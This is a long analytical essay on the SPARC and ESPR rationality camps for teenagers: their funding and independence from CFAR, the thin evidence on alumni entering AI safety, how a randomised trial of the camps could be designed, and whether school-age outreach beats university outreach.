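The figures for 2018 and 2022 are probably too high for the camp itself, since the organisers' own estimate for 2026 is much lower. US prices rose by more than a third between 2015 and 2025, so $90,000 in 2015 is about $120,000 in recent money, which is within the organisers' range. The cost of feeding, housing and teaching 30 students therefore seems to have barely changed after inflation. On those numbers, at least $200,000 a year of the 2022 grant was available for something else. SPARC had most likely become more than a summer camp, because the 2016 grant had set money aside for staff, former students and reserves, and the 2018 grant was for SPARC "and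 related activities", according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. SPARC may also have saved some of the 2022 grant.

The low figure for 2015, on the other hand, understates the camp's cost because the instructors donated their time. The planned half-time logistics post alone would have cost more than half of that year's budget. EuroSPARC's grant is a better guide to the cost with paid teachers, since CFAR used part of it to pay instructors for the camp and their preparation. The grant came to $6,000 per student for eight days, although it also included CFAR's general costs and a cushion for unexpected expenses.

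A workshop for older students would not necessarily have cost more. In the same round as its grant to SPARC, FLI recommended $111,757 for CFAR to run a workshop for 45 promising AI students, or about $2,500 each. SPARC's organisers were spending a similar amount per student on teenagers who, unlike those who had already chosen AI, might go into any field. But they were also young enough that their choice might still be influenced.

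### ESPR becomes FABRIC

In May 2019, CFAR announced the handover of ESPR to Kulveit's new organisation, which was legally based in the Czech Republic and ran the August camp. Open Philanthropy continued to fund ESPR. Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support* reproduces a grant text in which Open Philanthropy's staff noted that ESPR had recently become independent of CFAR and recommended $510,000 over two years, 50% more than the last grant through CFAR.

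The separation came at a good time for everyone, because CFAR was contracting. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it a final "exit grant" of $375,000, meant to cover about a year while it looked for other donors. Then the pandemic stopped its workshops, and in June its staff announced a sabbatical. If the camp had still been a CFAR program, it would have needed money and attention from an organisation short of both.

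ESPR grew instead. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, more resources allowed the Prague team to run several camps a year from 2022, and it adopted the name FABRIC for all of them in 2023. PAIR, the camp on AI and reasoning, began that summer. The team held its first camp in Asia, the Asian Spring Programme on Rationality (ASPR), in Taiwan in early 2024. *ASPR and WARP* announced it together with the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), a joint venture with SPARC that alternates between Europe and the United States. The American and European camps therefore still work together, although they no longer share a parent organisation. ESPR's organisers now count almost 400 former students across the camps, most of them still at university or younger.

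The expansion may have peaked. ESPR's organisers list four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and two (ESPR and PAIR) for 2026. At around 30 students each, places would fall from about 120 to 60. Some of the drop may only reflect which organisation lists each camp, if SPARC handles WARP in the years when WARP meets in America. The drop also came as FABRIC's funding sources were changing.

ESPR's organisers now say that a grant from Carina Initiatives pays for FABRIC's work. Carina says it aims to build a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, so that more children from more communities reach the frontiers of science and technology. Its description of this purpose doesn't mention AI risk or effective altruism. Its reason for funding camps in Somerset is unclear, though it may value them as models or for their American students. FABRIC still has support from people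 concerned about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC* records $85,000 in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of this, $75,000 was a matching pledge, which usually depends on other donors giving as well.

### SPARC on its own

SPARC left CFAR later and more quietly. In 2022, two years after its exit grant to CFAR, Open Philanthropy was still funding SPARC through CFAR. Its staff had evidently come to judge the camp separately from its sponsor. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* lists SPARC itself as the recipient of $180,000 in August 2024, and Good Ventures, the foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, records the same grant. SPARC had probably become a separate legal entity by then. It now operates as Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition Inc., with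 its own charitable status.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to the independent SPARC was also an exit grant. Its staff gave no public reason for stopping. They may have decided that the camp no longer needed their support, or that the money would do more elsewhere, but outsiders have no good way to tell which.

In its place, the organisers' 2026 appeal on Manifund lists $120,000 from "quant sponsors", firms that use mathematics to trade in financial markets. The organisers say they don't want these to be SPARC's only sponsors. The money covers a camp at the lower end of their estimate but falls up to $30,000 short at the upper end. They wanted donations for students' own projects during and after the camp. In the past SPARC has helped students run maths competitions at their colleges and organise retreats for programmers and writers, and has helped former students from abroad or from poorer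 families apply to American universities. Manifund returns donors' pledges if a project misses its minimum target.

Trading firms are interested in SPARC's students because they compete hard for people who did well in olympiads, and they pay new graduates far more than a doctoral stipend. The organisers don't say why they want other sponsors, but a camp that hopes some of its students will work on AI safety has a clear reason not to depend on employers who want to hire the same people. The staff also include an employee of Hudson River Trading, and SPARC has had guest speakers from Citadel.

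AI safety is at least as well represented. Other staff work at MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, and at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Anthropic has sent speakers. Zhang, who taught at the camp in its early years, still directs it and is now a professor at San Jose State University. Independence changed who holds the money and employs the staff, and it exposed both camps to the loss of a generous funder. SPARC's interest in AI safety came from its instructors in 2012 and now comes from instructors at newer organisations. Independence does not seem to have weakened that interest, since the organisers advertise the subject to donors more prominently now than when CFAR was their sponsor.

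## Which alumni went into AI safety, and did the camps cause it?

People who know former students of SPARC and ESPR say some went into AI safety. But the camps' own accounts of their alumni don't name any who did, and apparently nobody has published a comparison that could show whether the camps influenced that choice.

### The alumni on record

Most students at both camps are minors, so it is fair to name only the few who have written as adults about attending or whom a camp or its director has mentioned publicly.

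| Former student | Camp | Later work on record |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | SPARC, 2013 and 2014 | SPARC counsellor, 2015 |
| Ofer Grossman | SPARC, year not given | SPARC staff member by 2018 |
| Founders of AlphaSheets | SPARC, years not given | Spreadsheet software for finance |
| Owen Shen | EuroSPARC, 2016 | ESPR admissions and counselling, 2017 |
| Stag Lynn | EuroSPARC, 2016 | ESPR staff, 2017 to 2021; independent researcher on human behaviour |

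None of this is work on AI safety. Camps write about their own staff, which is the main reason four of the five entries are people who came back to work at the camps. ESPR's staff page lists Lynn as a 2016 alumnus, for instance, because Lynn became an instructor. A former student who joined an AI safety team at 24 without publicity would not be recorded this way.

In 2018 Davey cited AlphaSheets as an early sign of SPARC's influence. He described its founders as "AI-oriented" alumni, but their product was a shared, programmable spreadsheet meant to reduce errors in financial work. Other alumni were running a "hacker house" with people in Silicon Valley. Zhang compared these groups to little sparks and said he was excited about the next five years.

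Those five years ended in 2023. In their 2026 fundraising appeal on Manifund, SPARC's organisers write that alumni have founded "high valuation companies" and published notable research, but they give no names or numbers and don't mention careers in AI safety. A list of alumni in the field would have helped the appeal, because the camp teaches AI safety. The organisers may have left it out to protect people's privacy, or because they never compiled one.

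EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* quotes ESPR as saying that its past participants include gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, web entrepreneurs and student researchers. Students usually win those medals before the camp or soon afterwards, so the description mostly reflects whom ESPR admits.

Several people on ESPR's staff page work on AI safety. Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Jan Kulveit leads an alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, where Tomáš Gavenčiak works on how AI systems could learn human values. The page calls only Lynn a former student, so it gives no reason to count these three as alumni. Their presence shows that ESPR can attract AI safety researchers as teachers, but not that it produces them.

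### What insiders said in 2020

The most direct claims about alumni in AI safety come from a September 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck (2020) argued that EA's supporters had become too pessimistic about reaching teenagers, and cited SPARC and ESPR as exceptions to the poor record of such outreach. Buck knew "a decent number" of alumni of the two camps who had gone on to work directly on EA's top-ranked causes, and thought some of that work was really promising, but didn't say how many had chosen AI safety.

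One commenter was much more doubtful and could not think of anyone in the UK or the EU who had come through SPARC, EuroSPARC or SHIC (a separate program that taught EA in schools) and was now working full time on EA. The commenter inferred that the programs converted fewer than 1% of their students. Another replied that at least a couple of people at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk, had been through one of the programs, but didn't want to name them in public and didn't know whether the program deserved the credit.

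The commenter's inference that the rate was below 1% was too strong. EuroSPARC had planned for about 20 students in 2016, and even the oldest were only about 23 at the time of the discussion. If 14% of such students eventually went into the field, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that a group of 20 included none of them, even after everyone had finished studying. To rule out a rate of 1% in the same way, the commenter would have needed to follow about 300 alumni who had finished studying and find none in the field. A third participant expected that nearly all the European alumni would still be at university.

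A fourth commenter had looked at the output of similar programs and was excited about the career paths of a third of the participants. The commenter acknowledged that this assessment was subjective, that they had an incentive to be optimistic, and that nobody knew how many of those careers would have happened anyway.

In one thread, people close to the movement suggested figures from under 1% to about 33%. They were partly counting different things, since full-time work on EA is a narrower category than an exciting career, but they also had no data to settle the question. Benjamin Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, the EA movement's main careers organisation, wrote that the lack of a track record counted against reaching out to high-school students. He had not seen data from SPARC, which he said could change his mind. SPARC had existed for eight years by then, and if Todd had seen no figures,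 they probably didn't exist in any usable form.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, the camps' main funder, surveyed people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in doing it. Longtermist work aims to improve the long-run future, and AI safety is a large part of it. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that 217 people took part. Open Philanthropy had invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers knew and thought likely to do a great deal of good. It asked them what had led them to this work, and asked specifically about 34 organisations, writers, groups and discussion sites.

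According to Rose, the influences that respondents credited most consistently include 80,000 Hours, FHI, university and local EA groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. OpenAI, CFAR and the LessWrong forum were in a second tier. Rose's summary does not mention SPARC or ESPR.

Rose published only part of the results for organisations, to avoid ranking them in public, so the published results tell us little about the camps. The camps may have been among the 34 and scored low, scored respectably and gone unmentioned, or not been on the list. Some of CFAR's credit may belong to the camps, because both had ties to CFAR and a respondent who had spent a summer at either could reasonably have ticked CFAR. The published results don't separate the camps from CFAR's other work.

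The survey's timing also made the camps' influence hard to measure. Rose thinks most of the influences reported in the survey date from 2015 to 2018. A student who went to SPARC at 17 in those years was between 19 and 22 by late 2020, and would have needed to have already impressed one of Open Philanthropy's advisers to be invited to take it. The survey could more easily have included students from SPARC's first three summers, but there were only about 90 of them.

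Rose notes that the respondents were mainly success stories. A former student who was put off by the camp, or who liked it and became a doctor, was very unlikely to be in the sample. The survey could therefore show that a camp had mattered to some people who now do this work, but not what share of its students ended up there. Rose thought that even five respondents naming the same influence would be worth knowing about, because each was likely to do so much good. If five of the 217 had named SPARC, that would have been fair evidence that the camp had some influence.

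### What ESPR's students took away in 2017

Shen's post-mortem of ESPR 2017 has the only figures on how students responded to either camp. When the organisers asked how glad they were to have attended, 72% of participants gave a 9 or a 10 out of 10. That is a good result, but it doesn't measure whether the camp led students into AI safety. Peter Hurford, commenting on Buck's post, said that good students try hard to make authority figures like them, so they may endorse ideas they don't hold strongly. Students might overstate how glad they were for the same reason, especially if they answered while the staff were still around.

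Shen was less sure that students got "much in the way of concrete takeaways". From the survey and his own impressions, he estimated that 67% of them, around 20 students, took something away, and that 17%, around six, got a lot out of the camp in terms of EA or rationality. These figures are rough, since they imply classes of 30 and 35. Students often told one another that they had no idea how to explain ESPR at home. Shen took this as a possible bad sign, since people who can't describe what they learned may not have organised it well enough to use it.

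The more serious difficulty in crediting the camp is that most of the six students who did best by Shen's standard had encountered EA or rationality before attending. He had noticed the same thing in 2016, when he was one of those students himself.

Shen thought most of the students with earlier exposure would not have become more involved without ESPR, because few of them lived near an active community. One of the 2017 students disagreed, saying they had already been involved and would have stayed involved without the camp, though it might lead to more contact with others who shared their interests. Shen said he would change his mind about admitting more newcomers if people with no earlier connection to these ideas suddenly became very involved, and it wasn't clear that this had happened.

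### Why a list of names would not settle it

Even a complete list of SPARC alumni in AI safety would not show the camp's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between the number on the list and the number there would have been if SPARC had never existed. Nobody can observe the second number directly.

The share of alumni who would have gone into AI safety without attending a camp is probably well above zero, because the camps select students who are already more likely to do so. Staff pick students for curiosity and ability, and mathematical talent often leads people into AI research. Advertising also affects who applies. Shen thought ESPR found capable applicants largely because of where it advertised, and teenagers who read rationality blogs were presumably more likely than others to see the advertisements.

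*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) gives an idea of how strong such effects can be. Of the respondents, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 7% had been undergraduates at MIT and about 8% at each of Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two about 12,000 each. MIT undergraduates were therefore at least twice as likely to end up in the survey as those at Oxford or Cambridge. The difference comes from the students MIT admits or from MIT itself, and olympiad winners are more likely than most people to go there, whether or not they attend SPARC.

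The survey's MIT respondents are a poor baseline for judging the camps' effect, because the average MIT undergraduate never won an olympiad or applied to a rationality camp. About 15 respondents had been MIT undergraduates, which is only one undergraduate in 300 even if they all came from the same four years. If three SPARC alumni had also responded, out of roughly 240 students by 2020, their rate would be one in 80, nearly four times MIT's, but that wouldn't show that the camp caused the difference. The right comparison is with people who won an olympiad and applied to a rationality camp but didn't attend.

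When the first SPARC students arrived in 2012, there were hardly any jobs in AI safety, but someone who left school in 2020 could find fellowships, courses and companies. If a larger share of later students went into the field, the cause could be better teaching at SPARC or the larger number of jobs, and comparing early and late camps could not show which.

The camps could even reduce the number of alumni who go into AI safety. A student who would have started a doctorate in machine learning might meet someone from a trading firm at SPARC and go into finance. Probably few do, but a count of alumni in AI safety would not include them.

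Other programs also share the credit. Open Philanthropy recommended $4,715,000 for ESPR's general support, including a London residency program for alumni. The grant probably came after July 2022, when the EA Forum's page put ESPR's funding from Open Philanthropy at $510,000. It is slightly larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other known grants to the camps combined. If a former student spends a season at the residency and then joins an AI safety group, the camp may have mattered only because it led to the residency. That would still be an effect of attending, but a funder choosing between a camp for 30 newcomers and a residency for people already interested would want to know which one led the student into AI safety.

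### How many students a test would need

Suppose, for example, that 5% of students like SPARC's would go into AI safety anyway and that the camp doubles this to 10%. A researcher could test this by comparing a group that attended with a similar group that didn't. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm if the camp has no effect (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (the power).

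These two standards correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The researcher adds them and squares the sum, which gives 7.84. The random variation in each group depends on its rate: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the students who attended and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the others, or 0.1375 together. The difference to detect is 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. The number of people needed in each group is therefore

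7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430.

A camp that takes 30 students a year needs about 14 years to teach 430 people. SPARC has had 15 summers, counting 2026, so its history would be just long enough if somebody had kept a comparison group from the start. If SPARC began keeping one in 2027, it would teach the last of the 430 in 2041. A student who was 17 that summer would turn 25 in 2049, and 25 is about the earliest age at which a research career is visible.

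The answer depends heavily on how large the effect is:

| Rate without the camp | Rate with the camp | People per group | Camps of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 | 77 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | 14 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 | 2 or 3 |

If SPARC quadrupled a rate of 5%, as its most enthusiastic supporters might hope, researchers could detect the effect with two or three camps' worth of students, given enough time. They could never detect a doubling from 1% with one camp. No one knows which row is closest to the truth, because no one has measured the rate for these teenagers without the camp.

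SPARC and ESPR could shorten the wait by pooling their students, which would get them to 430 in about seven years, though they would be testing the average of two somewhat different camps. The researchers could also make the comparison group larger than the group that attends, since following up a person who stayed at home takes little effort. With two such people for every student, about 360 students would be enough. Even with an unlimited comparison group, though, the researchers would need about 280 students, or nine to ten summers at one camp.

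### A lottery among near-equal applicants

This arithmetic assumes that the two groups would have turned out the same without the camp. The most reliable way to make that true, on average, is to choose attendees at random. Aparicio Fenoll, Coda Moscarola and Zaccagni (2021), in *Mathematics camps*, did this at a camp in the Italian Alps with few changes to the camp.

The Italian camp lasts three days. Each spring, teachers at 48 high schools in north-western Italy invite their best mathematics students, aged 14 to 18, who work in teams of about six on problems outside the school curriculum. In 2019 the researchers asked each teacher to choose the students they would normally send, plus their next choice. The researchers then drew one name from each class and left that student out. Nearly as many students attended as in a normal year, and the excluded students were about as able as the others,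 with almost equal results on a test before the camp.

A week after the camp, both groups took another test. Among the answers analysed, the 988 students who had attended solved an average of 4.62 of five problems, compared with 4.42 for the 400 who had not. The difference is clear but small, and the problems were so easy for these students that there was little room for improvement. Students who had attended also described themselves as less neurotic and more outgoing.

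The results on careers are the most relevant to SPARC and ESPR. Attending made students about 7 percentage points more likely to say they intended to go to university. It had no detectable effect on whether they wanted to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, with an estimated increase of 2 points and a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. So even with almost 1,400 students, the trial could not rule out the 5-point change in the example above. It also measured only students' plans, which they reported a week later.

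SPARC or ESPR could copy the main idea by choosing 60 finalists whom the staff would be happy to admit and drawing 30 of them by lot. The other 30 would be the comparison group, and the camp would be as full as before. How much the camp would lose by using a lottery depends on how well the staff can tell finalists apart, and Shen's account of ESPR's admissions suggests the loss might be small. He thought the interviews were good at screening out unsuitable applicants, but that the 20th best candidate might not have differed much from the 50th. Some of the staff's bets on particular students worked out and others didn't.

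If the organisers were certain about some applicants, they could admit ten outright and draw lots for the other 20 places. The trial would then not measure the camp's effect on those ten, who might be the ones the camp helps most, and it would take about 21 years instead of 14 to reach 430.

The comparison group would also have to stay away from the camps. Aparicio Fenoll and colleagues offered most of the excluded students a place the following year, which did not affect their study because it ended after a week, but would spoil one that ran for eight years. Disappointed finalists at ESPR could also apply again, or go to PAIR or SPARC. If a fifth of them did, and those camps worked just as well, the rate in the comparison group would rise from 5% to 6%. Each group would then need about 720 students instead of 430, which would take 24 summers to recruit.

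Researchers would also lose touch with applicants. Of the 1,870 Italian students in classes that followed the draw, 482 did not complete both questionnaires, even though their teachers handed them out in class. Many more would ignore an email from a camp that had rejected them at 17. Careers are easier to trace because most researchers have a public profile, but applicants should agree to be traced when they apply, and whoever decides which careers count as AI safety should not know who attended.

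The organisers could do a weaker version now by comparing the finalists both camps rejected in earlier years, the oldest of whom are now around 30, with the students they narrowly admitted. Aparicio Fenoll and colleagues cite two American studies that compared pupils just above and just below the admission cut-off for school gifted programs, and both found little or no effect on those pupils. SPARC's finalists would be a less tidy comparison, because the staff chose between them on impressions as well as scores and may have noticed an interest in AI that the rejected finalists lacked. Any such bias would probably make the camp look more effective, so if the two groups turned out about the same, it would be fairly strong evidence that the camp makes little difference to careers.

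Even that result would leave open the possibility that the camps matter because of a few exceptional students. In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected SPARC to broaden the horizons of "some students with extremely high potential", and the commenter who was excited about one career in three thought that a few outliers usually account for most of such a program's impact. If SPARC's value comes from one student per decade who becomes as important to AI safety as Christiano, a trial that counts careers will almost certainly miss it, because one more person in a group of 430 is too small a difference to detect.

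The organisers could investigate such cases using the application forms, where applicants wrote about themselves before the camp could influence them. If an alumnus who now leads an alignment team wrote at 16 about wanting to work on AI risk, the camp probably changed less than the alumnus remembers. If the form was all about number theory, SPARC would have a much better claim to some of the credit.

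## Is it more effective to reach people at 16 than at university?

Even if SPARC and ESPR steer some students into AI safety, the money might achieve more at a university, where students are older and closer to starting work. In a 2020 EA Forum post praising the camps' alumni, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that outreach to school pupils could be competitive with outreach to undergraduates, but he did not call it better. Nobody has directly compared the two, so the evidence comes from school programs that mostly disappointed, one selective program in Britain, and surveys asking people in the movement how old they were when they joined.

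### Shlegeris's case

Shlegeris thought that people become harder to recruit with age, at least once they reach their thirties, and that recruiting them before university might be even easier. Teenagers have more free time than adults, especially in the summer between school and university, and fewer people compete for their attention. They also have more decisions ahead of them. Someone who learns to compare causes at 16 can choose a degree with that in mind and has longer to practise the skill.

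The usual objection was that people had already tried outreach in schools and failed. Shlegeris replied that those programs were short and unselective, and he expected equally poor results from giving a few hours of talks to a few hundred undergraduates chosen without much selection. Many of the largest EA groups are at top universities, where they can choose from thousands of students who tend to be curious and open to new ideas. He wanted outreach to teenagers to work the same way, by finding places with many promising students and staying in touch with them for weeks or months. SPARC and ESPR, the two programs he considered exceptions, last ten days, which is shorter than he recommended unless the staff keep in touch with students afterwards.

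He admitted that talent is harder to find at school age, because schools, unlike universities, mostly don't gather able students in one place. Olympiads largely solve that problem for mathematics, but they don't show which students will come to care about AI risk. University groups have trouble predicting this too. Yale's EA group found no correlation between applicants' scores for its discussion program and how involved they later became. The London School of Economics group did find one, reported in *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted*, but applicants with high marks for writing became less involved.

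### What the school programs achieved

Catherine Low, a former teacher who managed Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), collected the results of the school programs in *High School EA Outreach* (2019). The largest was the Run to Better Days, an annual relay of about 1,000 km along the Australian coast. The runners, mostly medical students, stopped at schools to give talks on world poverty. In 2016 SHIC asked 11 university volunteers to set up school clubs, but none did. SHIC then coached pupils to run clubs themselves, and finally sent paid instructors into classrooms, mainly in Vancouver.

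| Program | Time with each student | School pupils reached | Lasting recruits on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Better Days | a talk of up to 40 minutes | about 24,000 | none |
| SHIC clubs run by pupils | about six one-hour sessions | 82 to 328 started | one |
| SHIC instructors' workshops | 1.5 to 4 hours | 2,580 by the end of 2018 | none |
| Low's course at her own school | 16 hours | 41 | two |

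The last column counts only pupils who stayed involved and probably wouldn't have found EA otherwise. The range for the clubs is wide because few of them returned SHIC's surveys, and the higher figure is based on the numbers student leaders reported for their own clubs.

SHIC's instructors were popular, and 19 of the 20 teachers surveyed were satisfied. Pupils were much more likely to choose a cost-effective charity after a workshop than before. But their interest rarely lasted. When SHIC invited 392 pupils to an advanced workshop, 17 expressed interest, five came, and two of those returned for the next one. SHIC also emailed a survey to 662 pupils three months after their workshops, and 58 started it. One of them had become vegetarian and another was raising money for an animal charity, but the pupils who replied were probably the keenest.

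Brenton Mayer, who helped run the relay and later worked at 80,000 Hours, found that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change career plans, led another 10 to 20 to eat less meat or run fundraisers, and raised less than $20,000 for recommended charities. He considered these results poor compared with those of running a university group. He also wrote that evidence of success at SPARC would probably persuade him that very targeted outreach worked, but not that outreach to schools in general did.

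These results fit Shlegeris's explanation fairly well. Two of the 41 pupils in Low's 16-hour course became involved long-term, and one of them switched from medicine to microbiology to work on global health risks. None of the thousands who had a single talk or workshop is known to have done anything comparable. But Low was also those pupils' teacher, so she saw them regularly and could remind them about the ideas after the course ended. She came to think her success had depended on that relationship. A camp has more hours with each student than she did, but its staff then go home to another city or country.

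SHIC had another handicap, unrelated to age. It left the words "effective altruism" out of its materials, partly so that parents and teachers wouldn't think it was recruiting for a movement. Pupils who liked the ideas therefore had trouble finding out more, and some may never have learned that the movement existed.

Some evidence suggests that age matters. The relay's organisers thought their talks worked better with older listeners, up to about 19, and the two audience members they influenced most were both university students. One was Peter McIntyre, who had already read Peter Singer and was giving away about 30% of his income when he met the runners. He later worked at 80,000 Hours and founded Non-Trivial, which runs online research programs for people aged 14 to 20. Low noticed that her final-year pupils were the most engaged, while younger ones treated the course as an intellectual exercise.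 SHIC's instructors, however, saw little difference in interest or understanding between age groups.

Baxter Bullock, who cofounded SHIC, disagreed with the more pessimistic conclusions. He argued that SHIC closed its workshops because it couldn't see its impact, and that it may still have had one. A pupil might use what they learned years later, when choosing a degree or deciding what to do with an inheritance, and a survey after three months wouldn't detect that. He's right that the surveys would miss such effects, but they would look the same if there were no later effects to find. His point is therefore a reason for uncertainty, not evidence that the workshops worked.

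### A selective program that measured itself

Leaf, a British organisation for teenagers aged 15 to 18, offers a better test because it combined selection with a residential stay. According to Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, its first residential program took 16 of about 70 applicants in 2021. In 2023, 755 people applied. That year, Leaf and the researcher Michael Noetel compared accepted students with those narrowly rejected, three months after the program, adjusting for differences between the groups. SPARC and ESPR have not published a comparable study.

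Leaf's director called the results disappointing. The accepted students showed some positive changes, but fewer than seemed to justify the cost, and he guessed that the 2023 program was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 one. He stopped prioritizing residential programs. A five-week online history course that Leaf ran at about the same time seemed to change students' university and career plans about as often as the residential program did, for much less money.

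The result is evidence that selection and a residential stay are not enough. It is weaker evidence about SPARC, which recruits from olympiads and has better-known teachers, and three months is too soon to see effects on careers. Leaf has also published only a summary, without the underlying figures. But the result is more credible because Leaf's director had every reason to want a good one and changed his plans after seeing it.

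Leaf's online courses are now very cheap. In early 2024 they cost about £250 for each student who completed one to the highest standard, perhaps a tenth of the cost of a place at SPARC. For winter 2026 Leaf chose 368 students from 3,901 applicants, and 87% of them earned a certificate. Parents' fees more than covered the cost of the courses, even though 42% of families paid nothing. *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, an appeal that also covers Non-Trivial, gives the cost of that organisation's two programs as about $300,000. One program took 137 fellows, so each place on it cost at most about $2,200.

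Nobody knows how many of these students will end up in useful careers. Leaf asked its winter students to rate, from 1 to 10, how much their career plans had changed, and the average was 5.1. There was no comparison group this time, and students who have just finished 25 hours of work on a course are likely to overstate its effect on them.

### How old were the people who joined?

At a workshop Shlegeris ran for a small group of fairly new longtermists, about two thirds raised their hands when he asked who had heard of EA before they were 18. Most of the others he'd asked wished they had heard of it earlier.

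Todd answered with data from the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement. Among respondents who gave themselves the highest engagement rating, the median age when they first heard of EA was 22. Average engagement was highest among people who first got involved at 20. David Moss, who analysed the survey, added that fewer than 5% of respondents had heard of EA before 18, and that this figure was probably an overestimate.

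Todd had also written that people who got involved at 18 were about as engaged as people who got involved at 40. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy checked the data and found that those who started at 18 were substantially more engaged, as were those who started at 15 to 17. Todd accepted the correction and said it counted in favour of outreach to young people. Moss then reported in more detail that people who started at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who started at 21, and that people who started at 17 resembled those who started at 22 or 23. Those who started at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged, but there were too few of them to be sure.

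On the corrected figures, recruits aged 17 look about as promising as recruits aged 22, if both stay involved long enough to fill in the survey. Someone who was enthusiastic at 16 and lost interest at 19 would probably not have answered, and there is no way to tell from the survey how many such people there were.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is a better check on the show of hands because it also covered longtermists. The median respondent first learned of EA or related ideas at 20, and 27% did so at 18 or younger. If 27% also applied to Shlegeris's workshop, the chance of ten or more raised hands in a room of 15 would be less than 1 in 500. His group was probably different in kind. Its members were newer, and EA only got its name around 2011, so many of Open Philanthropy's older respondents could not have heard of it at school. The median respondent found these ideas in 2015. The 27%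 figure may therefore be too low for today's teenagers, and two thirds is almost certainly too high.

When Open Philanthropy asked people the best age for them to have heard about EA, the average answer was 16. Many respondents wished they had heard before university because it would have changed what they studied. Only five wished they had heard later, three of whom had first heard at 18 or younger. Rose warned that people may want to look as though they were always sympathetic, or may remember their younger selves as more like their present ones, but he still thought the answers were a meaningful point in favour of outreach at school. The survey would also have missed almost anyone who heard about EA at 16 and found it off-putting.

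Newer surveys don't show the movement recruiting younger people. The median age at first involvement was 24 in Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Demographics* and again in the 2024 survey, where the average was about 28 for recent recruits and about 25 for the earliest ones. A separate analysis of the 2020 survey again found that engagement was highest among people who had joined at about 20.

These ages don't show which kind of outreach works better, because nobody knows how much effort went into each age group. For example, outreach to school pupils that produced 5% of the recruits would be more effective than average if it received 2% of the effort, but less effective if it received 20%. The share of young recruits may be low simply because few people tried to reach them.

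### What can go wrong between 16 and a first job

Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about SHIC, saw keeping students interested through university as one of the hardest parts of reaching them at school. They face four years of new friends and new ideas before they can do any direct work, while someone recruited at university has much less time to drift away. If a tenth of the remaining recruits lost interest each year, about 66% would be left after four years.

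Hurford also saw an advantage in starting early, because students could choose their degree and internships with EA in mind. But Hurford, who had discovered EA halfway through university, tried to work out what an earlier start would have changed and found no clear answer.

Todd doubted that EA had much special advice to give at that age. Ambitious teenagers already hear the good advice to go to a prestigious university, choose quantitative subjects and do internships. He thought advice was far more valuable to an adult choosing a cause or a charity, where some options might be over 100 times better than others by that person's own values. An adviser can also talk to an undergraduate about a particular job, whereas a school pupil has to be passed on to a university group, so Todd thought it made sense to get those groups working well first.

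Another commenter suggested more specific advice for pupils, such as studying economics, or thinking twice about medicine because one extra doctor makes little difference. Todd replied that mathematics and physics probably keep more options open, since a graduate in either can go on to a doctorate in economics but not the other way round. This further weakens the case for advising SPARC's students early, because most olympiad winners are already heading for the degrees Todd would recommend. Camps could still affect what those students do with a mathematics degree, and Todd agreed that four more years to think about which problem to work on would be useful.

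Some evidence counts against Todd's view. Low's pupil did change degree, and Leaf found that its early online course on choosing a degree affected students' choices, though fewer people than expected wanted to take the course.

The long wait for results also makes school programs harder to improve. Non-Trivial's staff wrote in their review of 2024 that their impact was difficult to assess two years after their first program, because participants usually need several years before they can help solve the problems. A university group can find out within a year or two whether its final-year members took relevant jobs, and change its methods if they didn't. Staff at a camp for 16-year-olds may run eight more camps before they learn whether the first one worked.

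### What a four-year delay costs

Shlegeris estimated the effect of delay by assuming that useful work loses 10% of its value for each year it is postponed, perhaps because the field will be more crowded later or the important decisions will already have been made. A pupil starting high school is four years younger than a student starting university, so the pupil's career is worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴). Recruiting pupils therefore makes sense only if it costs about 34% less per recruit. Shlegeris found it plausible that it costs 35% less, which would be just enough, but gave no data.

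The little evidence on price doesn't show such a saving. In 2015 a place at SPARC cost roughly the same as a place at CFAR's workshop for AI students. To make up for the delay at equal cost, the camp has to turn a larger share of its students into researchers than the workshop does. If a researcher's value falls by 10% for each year of delay, a four-year delay means the camp's share must be about 1.5 times as large. At 30% a year, only 24% of the value is left, and the share must be more than four times as large.

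| Loss of value per year | Left after 2 years | Left after 4 years | Saving per recruit needed to offset 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 34% |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 76% |

The two-year column is fairer for comparing a typical SPARC student, aged 16 or 17, with a first-year undergraduate, and the four-year column is better for comparing them with a student about to graduate.

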